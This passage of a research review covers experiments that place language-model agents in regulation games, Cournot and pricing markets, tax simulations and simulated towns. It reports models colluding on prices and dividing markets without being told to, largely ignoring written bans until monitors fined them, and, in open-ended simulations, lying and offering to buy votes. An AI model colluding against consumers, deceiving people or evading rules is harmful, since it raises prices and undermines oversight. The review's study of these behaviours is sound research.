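One possible reason is that these agents don't have the problem that punishment solves for people. Without sanctions, people's contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. Bin Tareaf ran two kinds of rule-based agent in the same public goods game as the language models. Conditional cooperators, which give more when others give more, went from contributing 48% of their tokens to 7%, a decline much like people's. Contributions from a simple learner, which repeats choices that have worked well, fell by only three percentage points, so the size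 of the fall depends on the rule.

Of the 11 language models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. Most started close to the human level, so a test of one or two rounds would have missed the difference from humans. In populations like these, there is little decline for punishment to prevent, and every token spent on it is a loss to the group.

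## Do models of regulation and enforcement predict what language model agents do?

Simple models have a mixed record of predicting what language model agents do when an outside authority sets and enforces the rules. An evolutionary model of AI regulation predicted some choices of two older language models, but those language models often reacted in opposite ways to the same change. Deterrence theory did better in simulated markets, where a written ban on collusion had little effect but monitored rules with fines sharply reduced it. The main studies of taxation differ in too many ways to show whether results transfer.

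### A game of users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models AI regulation as a game between three populations. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, which in this model means adopting it. Developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. Agents copy more successful members of their own population, using the rule described at the start.

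When the user adopts the system, the developer and the regulator each gain 4 points. The user also gains 4 if the system is safe. An unsafe system gives the user 0.8 if it is still slightly useful and -0.4 if it is harmful. The developer loses 0.5 by complying, and the regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 by enforcing. A regulator that catches a violator fines it 1.5, loses another 0.5 in doing so, and may receive a reward from the government. The table shows the payoffs when the user trusts.

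| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 4 - cost |
| Complies | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Violates | Enforces | 0.8 or -0.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 - cost + reward |
| Violates | Doesn't enforce | 0.8 or -0.4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer earns 3.5 by complying, whether or not the regulator enforces. Violating earns 2.5 with enforcement and 4 without it, so the developer violates only when there is no enforcement. If the developer complies, the regulator loses money by enforcing. If the developer violates, enforcing is profitable when the reward exceeds the cost plus 0.5. The reward must therefore be above 1 when enforcement is cheap and above 5.5 when it is expensive.

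Even a large enough reward doesn't settle matters. Enforcement makes developers comply, compliance makes enforcement unprofitable, regulators stop, and violations return. The populations circle around a point where neither side gains by switching. For developers, that is where a third of regulators enforce, because violating then earns 4 - 1.5/3 = 3.5, the same as complying. For regulators, it is where

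share of violators = cost/(reward - 0.5)

With a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 2, this is also a third. With a heavier fine, fewer regulators are needed to keep developers in check, but the typical share of violators stays the same because the fine doesn't appear in the formula. A larger reward for regulators reduces that share.

If unsafe AI is harmful, users gain from trusting AI systems as long as more than 1 in 11 developers comply. But when no users trust the systems, developers lose money by complying and regulators lose money by enforcing, so neither starts. Alalawi and colleagues tested conditional trust, where users adopt a system only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns nothing, while one that enforces against a compliant developer earns 3.5 if enforcement is cheap and loses 1 if it is expensive. In their simulations, conditional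 trust led users to adopt, developers to comply and regulators to enforce when enforcement was cheap, but not reliably when it was expensive.

### What GPT-4o and Mistral Large chose

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave the three roles to copies of a single language model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The agents couldn't communicate. The next table compares the most common outcomes when they played once. "Full cooperation" means the user trusts, the developer complies and the regulator enforces, and "no cooperation" means none of them does.

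| Trust and enforcement cost | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low | Trust if unsafe AI is still useful, with violations unless the reward is large; otherwise no cooperation | Mostly no trust, with some full cooperation if unsafe AI is useful | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Ordinary, high | Trust without safety if unsafe AI is useful; otherwise no cooperation | Mostly no trust | Full cooperation |
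| Conditional, low | Full cooperation | Mostly full cooperation | No cooperation |
| Conditional, high | Cycles at best; no cooperation if unsafe AI is harmful | More cooperation than predicted | No cooperation |

Conditional trust is the evolutionary model's main policy proposal, and the two language models reacted to it in opposite ways. When enforcement was cheap, conditional trust worked as predicted for GPT-4o but failed for Mistral Large. Mistral Large's choices fit the theory better when enforcement was expensive, but it made the same choices when enforcement was cheap, so it probably wasn't responding to the cost.

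The behavior that best matches the models' predictions is that GPT-4o agents acting as regulators enforced more often as the reward for catching violators rose, even when enforcement was expensive.

Some other choices are hard to explain under any interpretation of the payoffs. When unsafe AI is still useful, a user gets at least 0.8 points by trusting and nothing by refusing, yet GPT-4o's users mostly refused when enforcement took many points from regulators. Mistral's regulators often enforced against developers that complied, which lost them 5 points and left them with -1 instead of 4. GPT-4o also failed to choose the clearly better action in the harmony game described earlier, but its successor chose it, so some of these mismatches may disappear with newer models.

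Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's agents moved closer to the evolutionary prediction. Those playing developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while those playing users stayed low in trust. Mistral's agents cooperated less at first, then recovered, and mostly ended up trusting, complying and enforcing. The results for conditional trust over ten rounds are unclear, because Buscemi and colleagues conclude that users would withhold trust with both models but also describe Mistral's agents as mostly cooperative in this setting.

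A short personality description could undo the predicted result. In the version with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and harmful unsafe AI, the researchers gave one agent at a time a personality, for example by making the user risk-averse or the regulator strict. GPT-4o had mostly cooperated in this version without personalities. With them, the main outcome for both language models in most versions was a lack of cooperation.

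### Did the training data supply real-world attitudes?

Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o combined the payoffs with attitudes from its training data, in which the public only partly trusts AI, regulators are trying out new laws and developers vary in how careful they are. Their experiment can't test this hypothesis because every version is about AI regulation.

A fixed attitude towards AI doesn't explain the results well. GPT-4o went from mostly refusing to mostly trusting when trust became conditional, and Mistral Large often changed in the opposite direction, although the two companies probably trained their models on much of the same public text. The hypothesis could be adjusted to fit either change, but it didn't predict them. The models would also depart from theory if they misread the list of eight outcomes, and Buscemi and colleagues mention difficulty with mathematics as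 another possible cause.

A direct test would keep the payoffs and change the story, for example to one about diners, restaurants and hygiene inspectors. If the agents made the same choices as before, opinions about AI regulation could not explain their choices.

The prompt's wording may also have affected the results. In a companion study by much of the same team, the prompt describes the regulator as either trusting developers or requiring verification, then offers "Option A" and "Option B" without defining them. The payoffs show that Option A is requiring verification, the choice described second. The options for developers and users are reversed in the same way. If a model matched the options to the descriptions by order, its answer would have been recorded as the opposite choice. If the three-actor prompts were built in the same way, some of the apparent distrust could be a labelling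 error.

Both language models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the three-actor game on newer ones. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extends the same software, but to the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games. Results from a rerun on one current model might not apply to others, since Cuhel, Za and Panos found large differences among seven frontier models in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*.

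*Trust or Check?* (2026), a later evolutionary model, separates trust from adoption and measures trust by how rarely users check on the developer. A language model playing the user might be able to check with little effort, which the original game doesn't allow.

### Journalists as a fourth player

The companion study, *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), adds commentators who advise users. A commentator can pay to investigate, which guarantees correct advice, or guess and be wrong half the time. Correct advice earns a reputational benefit and wrong advice carries a penalty. Investigating is worthwhile if

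½ × (benefit + penalty) > cost of investigating

With a penalty of 1, any positive benefit is enough when the cost is 0.5, but the benefit must exceed 9 when the cost is 5.

In one version, commentators investigate developers, so users learn directly which systems are safe. The evolutionary model then predicts safe development with little need for a regulator. In the other version, commentators investigate regulators, and the model predicts that regulators will enforce if the cost is manageable.

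Balabanova and colleagues had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play both versions once. Commentators investigated when the benefit was high enough. When there was no benefit, a larger penalty made them investigate more. Both responses were in the predicted direction. When commentators investigated developers, most developers complied and regulators didn't enforce, which was also predicted.

Regulators also mostly failed to enforce when they were under investigation themselves. The researchers count this as a departure from the theory, but the choices could be consistent with the payoffs if these tests used the enforcement cost of 5 given in the full prompt they print. At that cost, a regulator whose developer complies still does better by not enforcing.

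### A written ban and an enforced one

Even when a regulator decides to enforce, enforcement still has to change what firms do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The paper built on an earlier finding, covered in the next section, that language model firms can collude without being told to.

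Two firms each make two products. In the earlier study's numbers, the price of a product is 100 minus half the total quantity made. Each firm's unit cost is 40 for one product and 50 for the other, and the product that is cheaper for one firm to make is more expensive for its rival. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If the firms divide the market, with each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more.

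The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules. In the second, a notice in their prompts prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program without a language model checked for signs of collusion, such as each firm concentrating on one product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

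Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. The collusion score runs from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Concentration measures how far one firm dominates each product, and specialisation measures how far a firm favours one product.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
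| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above equilibrium | 137% | 125% | 27% |

Complete division of the market in the worked example would raise concentration to 86% above equilibrium and specialisation to 267% above it. Without rules, the firms therefore went a little over halfway to complete division on both measures.

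In deterrence theory, a firm stops colluding when

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In theory, a ban without a penalty should change nothing, and the written ban changed little on average. Its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. When the rules are enforced, the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so a chance of about 56% of being fined in each round would outweigh the gain of 356. At the highest fine rate, a 20% chance is enough. Collusion fell in all six pairings under the enforced rules, as the theory predicts.

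The theory also predicts few fines if the threat works, because firms that know the rules and can calculate should comply from the start. Instead, the program issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. One reason is that the notices didn't give the fine rate until a firm had been fined, so the agents couldn't calculate beforehand. Learning from experience fits these results better than calculating in advance, although the study doesn't compare firms' behaviour before and after each fine.

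The penalties may not explain all of the reduction in collusion. Once a firm was under review, the notices in the enforced version also included an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and tracked the firm's progress. Following that instruction directly lowers both specialisation and concentration, the two measures behind the collusion score. The written ban listed market division as an offence but gave no such running feedback. The study didn't include a version with the same notices and no fines, which would have separated the effect of the advice from that of the penalties.

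A lower score also doesn't prove that consumers paid less, because firms can make both products and still restrict output. Total profits fell by 16% under the enforced rules. More competition could explain this, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

Written rules can affect language model agents. In the fisheries described earlier, non-binding plans and a single sentence about duty changed behaviour a great deal. The Cournot prompts gave each firm the explicit goal of maximising its long-run profit, which conflicted with the ban.

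Success with three language models also doesn't guarantee success with the next one. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) points out that a regulator can evaluate rules for a given set of participants, but independent developers keep adding models to that set.

### Taxes for two kinds of worker

A tax has to raise money without discouraging too much work. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate on an extra dollar earned at a given income:

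rate = (1 - G)/(1 - G + a·e)

G is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for people above that income, a describes how incomes are distributed near the top, and e is the elasticity, or how strongly income responds to the tax. If G is 0.5, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 50%. If e is 0.5 instead, the best rate is 33%. A tax designed for one kind of agent therefore suits another only if both respond to taxes to about the same degree.

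In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated workers that learned by trial and error and a government planner that learned tax rates in the same way. The workers are neural networks, which are more complex than the learners described earlier, but they too adjust to payoffs by a procedure the modeller wrote. In a one-step economy where each worker only chose how much to work, the planner's taxes closely matched Saez's. In a richer economy, where four workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, the planner's taxes beat Saez's by 8% on a measure of total welfare and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity, even though workers found ways to reduce their tax bills.

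*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers and the planner with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. Up to 100 workers, with personas based on American census data, chose their weekly hours. With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93% over the actual federal rates. A schedule adjusted by a grid search, which the researchers treat as the Saez benchmark, raised it by 114%. In a three-bracket version, a Saez schedule also raised welfare more than the planner's rates did. These results contradict the abstract, which describes the planner as improving on Saez taxes.

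The learned taxes therefore did better than Saez's with one kind of worker and worse with the other. That doesn't show that language model workers respond to taxes differently, because the two studies also used different jobs, numbers of workers, planners and methods of calculating the Saez taxes. Karten and colleagues started that calculation from their own planner's solution, which gave the Saez taxes an advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that even within the earlier study's economy, the ranking depends on how welfare is measured and which responses the simulation allows.

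Part of the workers' response to taxes may also have come from the prompts. In one example, a worker is told that reducing its hours lowered its welfare, so it needs to work more. This is close to a rule for finding the best number of hours, so a sensible reaction to taxes is weak evidence that the model would find such a rule without help. Personas also had a large effect, because the language model judged from a worker's persona whether it was satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost a fixed amount of welfare.

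Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly voted each other into office and kept the third about 25% worse off, much as simple models of majority rule predict. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year and welfare rose and fell with the winner's policy.

Neither study compared the two kinds of worker directly, which would require putting both in the same economy, raising the same tax rate by the same amount and measuring how much less each kind works.

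## Do pricing agents built on language models collude as learning algorithms do?

In simulated markets, sellers that run on language models often settle on prices well above the competitive level without being told to, much as sellers that run on simple learning algorithms do. Researchers call this algorithmic collusion, although the sellers never communicate and competition law generally requires an agreement. Language models reach high prices far sooner, but the level depends heavily on the prompt and the model. It is less clear whether both kinds of seller keep prices high for the same reason, because a recent audit disputes the usual explanation for the learning algorithms.

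### The pricing game

Most of this research uses a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers set their prices at the same moment, round after round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of the customers is

share = e^((2 - p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 - p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 - p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 is the quality of each product, the 0.25 sets how readily customers switch to a cheaper one, and the final 1 accounts for customers who buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, so with 100 customers the first seller makes a profit of 100 × share × (p₁ - 1).

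| | First seller earns | Second seller earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The Nash equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92. This makes the pricing game a social dilemma in which undercutting is the equivalent of defection.

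If the second seller responds to any price cut by charging 1.47 forever, as a Grim player would, the first seller gains 7.5 from the cut and loses 11.4 in every later round. Cutting is unprofitable if the first seller values the next round's profit at about 40% or more of this round's, which means a discount factor, δ, of at least about 0.4. Most of the studies set δ at 0.95.

### How a Q-learner sets its price

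A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates, one for each combination of a situation and a price. In this market, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 permitted prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After charging price p in situation s, earning a profit and arriving in a new situation s′, the learner updates one estimate:

new Q(s, p) = (1 - α)·Q(s, p) + α·[profit + δ·(highest Q in s′)]

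The number α, here 0.15, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Suppose a seller's estimate for cutting its price is 600. The cut earns 41, but the rival then lowers its own price. The best estimate in the new situation is 500. The part in square brackets is 41 + 0.95 × 500 = 516, so the estimate falls to 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × 516, or about 587. The seller usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random one, but less often as training goes on.

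Calvano and colleagues found that pairs of Q-learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. The learners' profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting. This result mattered for policy because sellers that keep prices high by retaliating resemble a cartel.

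Other learning rules don't always produce the same result. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, review one study in which Q-learners that explored enough didn't collude, and another in which a different kind of algorithm colluded only sometimes. They also see little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. Pricing software of some kind does seem to affect margins in real markets. In German areas with two competing petrol stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted it.

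### Does retaliation keep the prices high?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in this market, then switched off learning and examined the final Q-tables. Prices averaged about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The retaliation pattern also appeared. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 99% of pairs, and both sellers returned to their earlier prices in 98%.

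But a forced price rise set off the same drop in 94% of pairs, which is odd if the drop is meant to punish undercutting. The return to high prices is also weak evidence of a strategy, because in 89% of pairs all 225 situations eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Those sellers would have returned there after any disturbance.

The learners also responded badly to a real threat. Against a program that started at a cooperative price and played Grim, 77% undercut it within four rounds and never regained its cooperation. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sellers had learned to keep prices high only with the partner they had trained with.

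The audit confirmed that a one-round price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. But the best long-run plan for undercutting would have raised a seller's profit by an average of 17.5%. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained, as in the original study, until their strategies stabilised. Retaliation therefore discourages the simplest deviation but not the most profitable one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the learners stop experimenting before they discover these gains.

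### The same market with language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers. They instructed it to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. The prompt contained the unit cost, a price ceiling and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. GPT-4 also wrote down plans and insights, which the harness copied into the next round's prompt.

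The researchers compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. In both, they told the seller to explore different pricing strategies. In the first, they also warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that undercutting the competitor typically increases sales. They ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 rounds each time.

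Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were substantially higher with the first, which led to some prices above the monopoly price and profits close to the monopoly level. With the first prompt, GPT-4 also consistently answered that a lower price sells more, so the reminder about undercutting gave it no new information. The wording must have changed what the model gave weight to.

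When the two sellers had different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt included the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more than the other. A firm could therefore gain by choosing the more aggressive prompt, and if many firms did so, collusion would weaken.

Wording mattered even more in a first-price auction where two bidders valued the item equally. In equilibrium, both bid the full value and earn nothing. With a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round. With a reminder that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%.

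The problem has persisted with more capable models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt and a high level of reasoning, and the average price was 1.79. But the result doesn't hold for every model and prompt. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price was 76% with the first prompt but only 29% with the second, for which the average price was below the competitive price.

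### Planting a reason

GPT-4's plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war, more often with the first prompt. Fish and colleagues tested whether writing this affected the price the model set. They reset finished runs to a point in the first 13 rounds, deleted the seller's insights, and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, taken from another run. Then they had the model set that round's price again.

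Over 3,024 such tests, the planted sentence raised the price by an average of 0.039. The deletion can't explain the rise, because sentences about undercutting, planted in the same way, lowered the price by 0.038. The price-war sentence had a larger effect with the second prompt (0.058) than with the first (0.020), perhaps because the first had already made the model less likely to cut prices.

So a worry about price wars in an agent's plans can raise prices, but it is less clear how much of the collusion this explains. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war, and each test measured the effect on a single round.

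### When the sellers differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether high prices survive when sellers differ in patience, information or technology. They started from a model of two sellers who both play Grim but may fail to notice a cut. In this model, a seller keeps to the high price only if

δ ≥ (D - C)/[D - C + ρ·(C - N)]

Here D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding, N the competitive profit and ρ the chance that the rival detects a cut. With the profits in the first table, the threshold is about 0.4 if the rival is certain to detect a cut and 0.87 if the chance of detection is 10%. The model therefore predicts less collusion when one seller is impatient or can't see the other's price.

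The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each combination of sellers. The prompts set the discount factor at 0.95 for patient sellers and zero for impatient ones.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | Collusion possible |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | No collusion |
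| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | Less collusion |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | Less collusion |
| Language model and Q-learner, learning off | 1.51 | 2% | None from the model |
| Language model and Q-learner, learning on | 1.58 | 8% | None from the model |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% | None from the model |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | Less, by classical theory |
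| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | Less, by classical theory |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | Less, by classical theory |

The theory predicted the direction of the effects of patience and information, but not their size. Under the theory, a seller that ignores the future should undercut any collusive price, so the third row should show no increase. The effect of information also arises partly because the seller without price data failed to infer its rival's price cuts from its own sales, which it could still see. In this market, a fall in sales at an unchanged price means that the rival has cut its price.

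The figures for three or more sellers understate the collusion, because Keppo and colleagues compare them with the competitive price for two. More sellers lower the competitive price, to about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five under the same demand formula. Measured against those prices, the increases are 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for three, and four were as far above their competitive price as two were above theirs. Prices took longer to settle with more sellers, at 195 rounds for two, 208 for three and 542 for four, and with five they never settled. Larger groups found it harder to coordinate, as classical theory predicts, but customers were worse off with three sellers than with two.

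Keppo and colleagues think a language model fails to collude with a Q-learner because the Q-learner can't interpret its attempts to cooperate. The audit suggests a simpler explanation, that an unfamiliar partner may be enough to cause the failure. Q-learners that had trained separately set prices only about 4% above the competitive level when paired with one another.

A smaller repeat of the experiment with GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern but more extreme prices. Two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, while two impatient sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost. Neither price maximises profit, even for the stated level of patience. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the patient pair's average price to 1.04. In the Cournot market described earlier, however, the written ban had little effect on average.

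### Mixing models from different companies

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as the naming and minority games showed, so coordination might be harder for sellers that run on different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this with four sellers and cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model. All ran with little or no reasoning. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The second column shows how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%).

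| Four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | -15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. Their negative figure therefore doesn't mean that they competed.

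Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to be more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, while the market with one of each model was less collusive than expected. The results for individual mixtures are uncertain because, with so many comparisons, some would differ by chance. Lee also notes that mixed pairs in the Cournot experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues colluded about as much as same-model pairs. That experiment built on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which firms run by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o divided a two-product market between them without communicating.

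Much of the difference between mixtures comes from the opening price. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for up to 30 rounds, after which these two models rarely changed them. Markets with Gemini sellers started higher and usually settled at a higher price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

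The model that kept prices high earned less than its rival. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79, which was enough for DeepSeek to earn clearly more. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. A competition authority that looked for the firm with the highest profits would therefore miss the firm whose model had kept prices high.

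### How far the older result transfers

The most general finding, that sellers can end up above the competitive price without being told to collude, transfers to many language models, but the price level doesn't transfer reliably. Q-learners averaged 1.78 in the audit, close to the 1.79 of GPT-5.2 and the 1.80 of DeepSeek-R1, but the similarity is partly coincidental. Two sellers that both charged a steady 1.79 would each earn about 32.5 per round. GPT-5.2's sellers earned an average of 27.2, so their prices must have varied considerably between runs or between sellers. Other models ended anywhere from below the competitive price to above the monopoly price. The Q-learners couldn't have priced as high as Gemini's 3.00, because their highest permitted price was 1.97.

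The limit on which prices Q-learners can choose is one reason these experiments aren't fully matched comparisons. Language model sellers can choose almost any price, and Q-learners collude less when they have more prices to choose from. In the audit, increasing the number of permitted prices from 15 to 200 lowered the average price from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price, with the same amount of training.

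Language model agents clearly take a different path to high prices than Q-learners do. The audit trained each pair of Q-learners for two million rounds, whereas two patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled in about 200 and most of Lee's markets without GPT settled within 30. Q-learners reach high prices by trial and error, but Gemini and Claude began with high prices and settled before competition had brought them down.

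Language model agents respond to a change in incentives in the same direction as Q-learners if the change is large and explicit. Q-learners collude less when they are less patient, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini colluded less with a discount factor of zero. But when Fish and colleagues added a milder instruction to their second prompt, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69. This is consistent with theory, because the instruction gave no discount factor, and a seller that valued the next round's profit half as much as this round's could still sustain the monopoly price. However, the sellers also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often in their plans, a sensitivity to wording that no model of discounting would predict and that Q-learners don't have.

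The evidence on why prices stay high is the hardest to interpret. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 sellers lowered their prices after a rival did, which they consider consistent with punishment, but the average response was weak. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, a seller with the first prompt cut its own by about 0.01 in the next round. If large cuts drew the same proportional response, a seller that went from 1.92 to 1.66 and stayed there would earn about 39 per round instead of 34, because its rival would come down only to about 1.87. The estimate of the response comes from ordinary play, so a large and sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But Lee's models rarely retaliated late in the game either. Both kinds of seller may therefore keep prices high partly because they don't try the cuts that would be profitable.

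Language model agents differ from Q-learners in how they price against a new rival. A Q-learner's high prices depend on the rival it trained with, so replacing that rival largely removes them until the new pair has learned together. Gemini and Claude needed no such training and earned their highest profits in a market they shared. Breaking up established pairs of sellers could therefore lower prices for a while among Q-learners, but it would probably do little among language models like these.

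## What do open-ended simulated societies show that scripted models cannot?

In an open-ended simulation, agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language or choose from a very large set of actions. Such simulations have produced lies, false pleas for money and offers to buy votes that nobody had written into a rule. The simulations are much weaker evidence about what causes such behavior. In the best-known case, agents in a simulated town turned to crime, but the prompts had listed punching among the ways to gain influence.

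### The first simulated town

Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google started this line of work in 2023 with 25 agents in a small virtual town. Each agent ran on the model behind ChatGPT, with added memory, reflection and planning. The software stored what each agent observed and retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. For reflection, the model occasionally drew general conclusions from these entries, and the software stored them as new memories. For planning, the model wrote a schedule for the day and revised it when something happened.

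The main measure was believability. People ranked the agents' answers to interview questions and preferred those of the full agents to those of versions that lacked some of the additions. The researchers also gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and two simulated days later 13 of the 25 agents knew about it. Rule-based models of rumours produce the same kind of spread, but in those models the modeller writes the rule for passing news on. Neither measure tests how agents respond when an incentive changes.

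### One turn with a game master

Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, lets agents attempt anything they can describe. A game master, which also runs on a language model, turns each attempt into an event. For example, an agent playing a worker might decide whether to join a strike.

1. The game master sends Ana an observation: the boss has cut wages, and an organiser has called a strike for tomorrow.
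2. Ana's harness adds her memories and asks the language model what she does. The output is that she looks for Ben in the canteen and promises to strike if he does.
3. The game master decides whether this works. It rules that Ana finds Ben and makes the promise.
4. Ben receives this event as an observation, and so does anyone else in the canteen. The boss, who is elsewhere, doesn't.
5. The next morning, the game master asks each worker to choose between striking and working, and calculates their scores.

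A rule-based version of the strike could consist of only the fifth step. In Concordia, nobody has to write a rule for promises, but the results also depend on the game master. If it tended to rule that Ben wasn't in the canteen, persuasion would look useless however well Ana argued.

### A contest in unfamiliar company

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that used this system. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small language model, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

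The contest had five settings. Workers decided whether to strike, friends with different tastes chose a pub, and fruit merchants haggled over prices. Two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games such as the prisoner's dilemma after discussing them. Teams developed their agents on public versions of these settings. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new versions, with partners the teams hadn't seen.

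Each agent played in two kinds of group. When it was a "resident", copies of it made up most of the group, which tested whether they would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. As a "visitor", it was in the minority and had to fit in with strangers. Evolutionary game theorists similarly study whether a strategy can resist invaders when it is common and spread when it is rare.

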